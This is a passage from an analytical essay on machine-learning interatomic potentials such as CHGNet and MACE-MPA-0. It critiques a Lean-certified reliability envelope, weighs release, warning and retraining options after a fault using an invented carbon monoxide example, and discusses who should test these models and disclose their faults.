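*Proof-Carrying Materials* proposes a more formal notice, a certificate that combines a reliability envelope with a machine-checked proof. The envelope is a set of bounds on composition and structure inside which the potential is supposed to be reliable. Basu and Chakraborty produce it in four steps:

1. State an initial claim, in this case that CHGNet is reliable for materials whose heaviest element has an atomic number of 83 or less.
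2. Run 200 queries and sort the results into passes and failures.
3. Set each upper bound at the 75th percentile of the passing materials. To allow for chance, recompute this percentile on 1,000 random resamples and use the cautious end of the 95% interval.
4. Write the bounds into Lean.

In the main example, this lowers the maximum atomic number from 83 to 70. It also limits the average atomic mass to 164 and requires a band gap of at least 0.92 eV.

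The weakness is in step 3, which uses only the passes and so shrinks the envelope whether or not the failures lie outside it. Suppose 1,000 materials include 68 passes and 932 failures, and both groups have the same distribution of atomic numbers. A cut at the 75th percentile keeps 51 passes and 699 failures, so passes still make up 6.8% of the materials inside the envelope.

The heuristic adversary found brass, an alloy of copper and zinc, on its 47th query, with a recorded error of 10.49 eV per atom. The new atomic-number limit of 70 does not exclude brass, because its heavier element, zinc, is number 30. Only the band-gap rule excludes it, along with every other metal. The new DFT calculations provide no evidence for the limit either, because none of the 20 materials contains anything heavier than barium, number 56. Basu and Chakraborty justify the limit by noting that all counterexamples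 above 70 failed, but this would be true of any limit because a counterexample is by definition a failure.

The published numbers are also inconsistent. The method requires at least 30 passing results, but 200 queries with a failure rate of 86% leave only 28. The text sets the maximum atomic number at 70, but the printed Lean file sets it at 62.21. A compound whose heaviest element is europium, number 63, would be inside the envelope in the text but outside the one in the certificate.

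### What the Lean proof establishes

The main proof assumes that CHGNet meets the error limits for every material inside the bounds, and concludes that it meets them for any particular one. Lean checks that the conclusion follows from the assumption, but not that the assumption is true. Basu and Chakraborty state the assumption openly so that an expert can inspect it.

A proof about an empty set of materials would be worthless, so a second theorem shows that the envelope is not empty. Its example has 2.71 elements, a maximum atomic number of 32.60 and 17.40 atoms in the repeating cell. No real material can have these values, so the theorem shows that some list of numbers satisfies the bounds, but not that any material does.

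Another proof adds up errors with the triangle inequality:

|E_true − E_model| ≤ |E_true − E_DFT| + |E_DFT − E_model|

If DFT is within 0.1 eV per atom of reality and CHGNet is within 2 eV per atom of DFT, the total error is at most 2.1 eV per atom. A comment in the printed code gives the total as 0.6, which would require a limit of 0.5 for CHGNet. Both limits are too loose for a screen that separates materials by 0.025 eV per atom.

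The benchmark contradicts the assumption, since apparently only seven of the 97 materials inside the envelope met the limits (the reported precision of 7.2%). The 95% confidence interval for that share is about 3.5% to 14%, so even at the upper end, most of the certified materials would be outside the limits.

Basu and Chakraborty compared this envelope with one from conformal prediction, a standard statistical method for setting error bounds. The conformal envelope contained 1,924 materials at a precision of 6.8%, which means about 131 good materials. Their own envelope has nearly the same precision but keeps only about seven good materials, though they present its much smaller size as an advantage.

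These figures may understate CHGNet's accuracy, because many of the stored errors probably compare an artificial structure with a relaxed crystal. Even then, the certificate would be unsound, because its bounds come from the same data.

A better certificate would be based on a test of the assumption on new, randomly chosen relaxed crystals from inside the bounds. If 300 of them produced no failures, the failure rate within the bounds would be below 1% with 95% confidence. Lean could then check how that result combines with other stated errors. AMLAS, a published method for writing safety cases for machine-learning components, relies on people to make the argument. Basu and Chakraborty offer Lean proofs as the machine-checked evidence that safety cases lack, but someone would still have to defend the assumption.

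### The choices after a confirmed failure

| Choice | When it makes sense | Closest existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Release unchanged | The effect disappears in realistic use | None of the documents records such a decision |
| Release with stated limits | Users can recognize the affected cases and have an alternative | MatterSim's warning about surfaces |
| Withhold a function | One output or group of elements is unreliable | MACE-MDP, which predicts only electrical properties |
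| Retrain | The fault affects common uses and developers know how to repair it | Orb-v3, after the tests on pairs of atoms |
| Withdraw | The fault is basic and a better version exists | The first small UMA model |

The match is inexact in places. MACE's *Foundation models* says MACE-MDP is unsuitable for energies and forces, but the model's developers designed it that way rather than removing a faulty output.

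Withholding a single function of an ordinary potential is difficult because relaxing a crystal and simulating a catalyst use the same energies and forces. A developer cannot disable only catalyst simulations, but can disable an element, a stress output or a calculation mode. A commercial service could also remove a ready-made workflow.

### A constructed example: the carbon monoxide barrier

The following decision is invented, but the facts about MACE-MPA-0 are real. Suppose that shortly before releasing the model, its developers had learned of the false barrier for carbon monoxide leaving copper.

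The fault is serious for predicting reaction rates on copper, because it makes the predicted rate roughly 2,300 times too low at room temperature, but it doesn't matter for most screening.

Few users simulate this process, but many could be using the model without having chosen it. According to its documentation, the MACE software has loaded MACE-MPA-0 by default since version 0.3.10. The documentation recommends different models, trained on MatPES, as the latest ones.

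Users would probably miss the fault, because the usual check is to compare the binding energy with experiment, and MACE-MPA-0 passes it. Lifting the molecule in small steps exposes the barrier, but probably only someone who already suspected a problem would try that.

Some DFT energies for retraining the model already exist, but the cause of the failure is unknown. Retraining could also make its other predictions worse, so the developers would have to repeat their other tests.

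In an invented example, the model would have 1,000 user groups, 20 of which study how quickly molecules leave copper. Each of those 20 groups would lose four weeks to an undetected fault. Repairing the fault would delay the release by six weeks, during which every group would use an older model and lose half a day per five-day week.

| Decision | Working time lost |
|---|---|
| Release without a warning | 20 × 4 = 80 group-weeks |
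| Release with a warning that half of the affected groups read | 10 × 4 = 40 group-weeks |
| Delay for a repair | 1,000 × 6 × 0.1 = 600 group-weeks |

On these numbers, the developers should release the model with a warning and repair it in the next version. Delay would be better only if more than 300 of the 1,000 groups studied this process. The calculation ignores wrong results that reach publication, which could justify a delay at a lower number. The warning might read:

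> MACE-MPA-0 predicts a false barrier of about 0.2 eV for carbon monoxide leaving copper, so it is unsuitable for calculating adsorption or desorption rates on copper. The fault does not affect the binding energy at the resting position. Predicted barriers for nitric oxide on palladium are also suspect, but no fault has been confirmed there. The attached script checks other surfaces.

The developers should also make the software display the warning when it loads the model, since people who never chose MACE-MPA-0 are unlikely to read its model card.

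Retraining is the better choice for the fault with oxygen on metals, because the cause is known and consistent training data exist. The errors reach several eV and affect catalysis, oxidation and contacts between metals and oxides. A warning that covered all of these would rule out much of the model's use beyond bulk crystals, and a program that blocked every structure containing nickel and oxygen would also stop the screening of ordinary nickel oxides. ACEsuit already offers a MACE model trained on MatPES, without the U correction. Developers could recommend it for surfaces and keep MACE-MPA-0 for bulk screening.

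### Who should test

Developers can search for failures before release, when fixing them disrupts nobody's work, and they know what the training data contain. They also decide which results to publish. Outsiders found all four faults that Rhodes and colleagues list for Orb-v2, which is good evidence that a developer's own tests are not enough.

Outside testers can find a fault in a model whose training data is closed, but they may be unable to explain it. Matbench Discovery's entry *MatterSim v1 5M* lists a closed training set of 17 million structures. If MatterSim had an error like the one for oxygen on nickel, outsiders could not inspect the training energies the way Warford and colleagues did with public data.

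Rivals have a motive to search thoroughly, but also to choose cases that favor their own product. Matlantis' *Comparison with Open Source MLIP* compares Matlantis-PFP with SevenNet-Omni on platinum, lithium hydride and liquid water. A rival's finding can still be reliable if it comes with the structures, scripts and DFT inputs, because others can then repeat it. But readers cannot tell from these files which tests the rival left out.

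Customers know which simulations matter to them, and the license for UMA makes them solely responsible for deciding whether the model is suitable. A laboratory can reasonably test a model for its own use, but laboratories would duplicate much of each other's work if each ran a full search of every new version. An independent group, such as the maintainers of a public benchmark, could run one search for everyone. It could give each potential the same budget and keep some tests secret so that developers couldn't train for them. It would need access to commercial models and permission to publish what it found.

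### Who needs to know about a failure

Someone who finds a failure in a potential could send the developer the full evidence, allow a few weeks for a reply and then publish. The main reason to wait is that the finding may be a false alarm. Secrecy matters less than it does in software security, where researchers often keep a flaw private until the developer has fixed it because attackers could exploit it. Potentials rarely have attackers. The finder could also publish an unconfirmed result, such as the attraction that SevenNet-Omni predicts between distant antimony atoms, and label it as unconfirmed.

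Matlantis runs its commercial potential on its own platform, so it could warn users directly by attaching a notice to every affected calculation. When it added modes for crystals without the Hubbard U correction, it kept the previous model available (*PFP Model v2.0.0 Release (Major Update) Announcement*, 2022). Keeping an old version lets researchers reproduce earlier work, but they may also continue using a faulty model without realizing it is faulty.

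Developers of open models cannot recall copies already downloaded. Meta requires contact details to download UMA, so it could at least email those users. Orbital Materials reports in *orb-models* that it dropped the first Orb models from its software because their successors were better for all uses. In a later notice there, it ended support for models from before version 4.1.0 because it was removing the old weights. Removing weights prevents new mistakes but makes published results harder to check.

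Disclosing a fault is harder when a model has been copied or used to develop other models. *kUPS-orb-jax* offers a converted copy of Orb-v3 and refers users to the original model cards for its limitations, so they would see a new warning only if they checked those cards. Some potentials are also trained using other potentials. Orbital Materials trained two of its fast Orb-v3 models on the predictions of a slower one, and Lang2MLIP used Matlantis-PFP as its reference. A fault in the original could pass to the new model, so the developers of derived models need to know about it too.

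Research affected by a model's fault is easier to trace when authors name the exact model they used. Microsoft asks for this in papers that use MatterSim, which has two public versions and loads the smaller, less accurate one by default. If a search later found a fault in only one version, readers could tell which published results to check.
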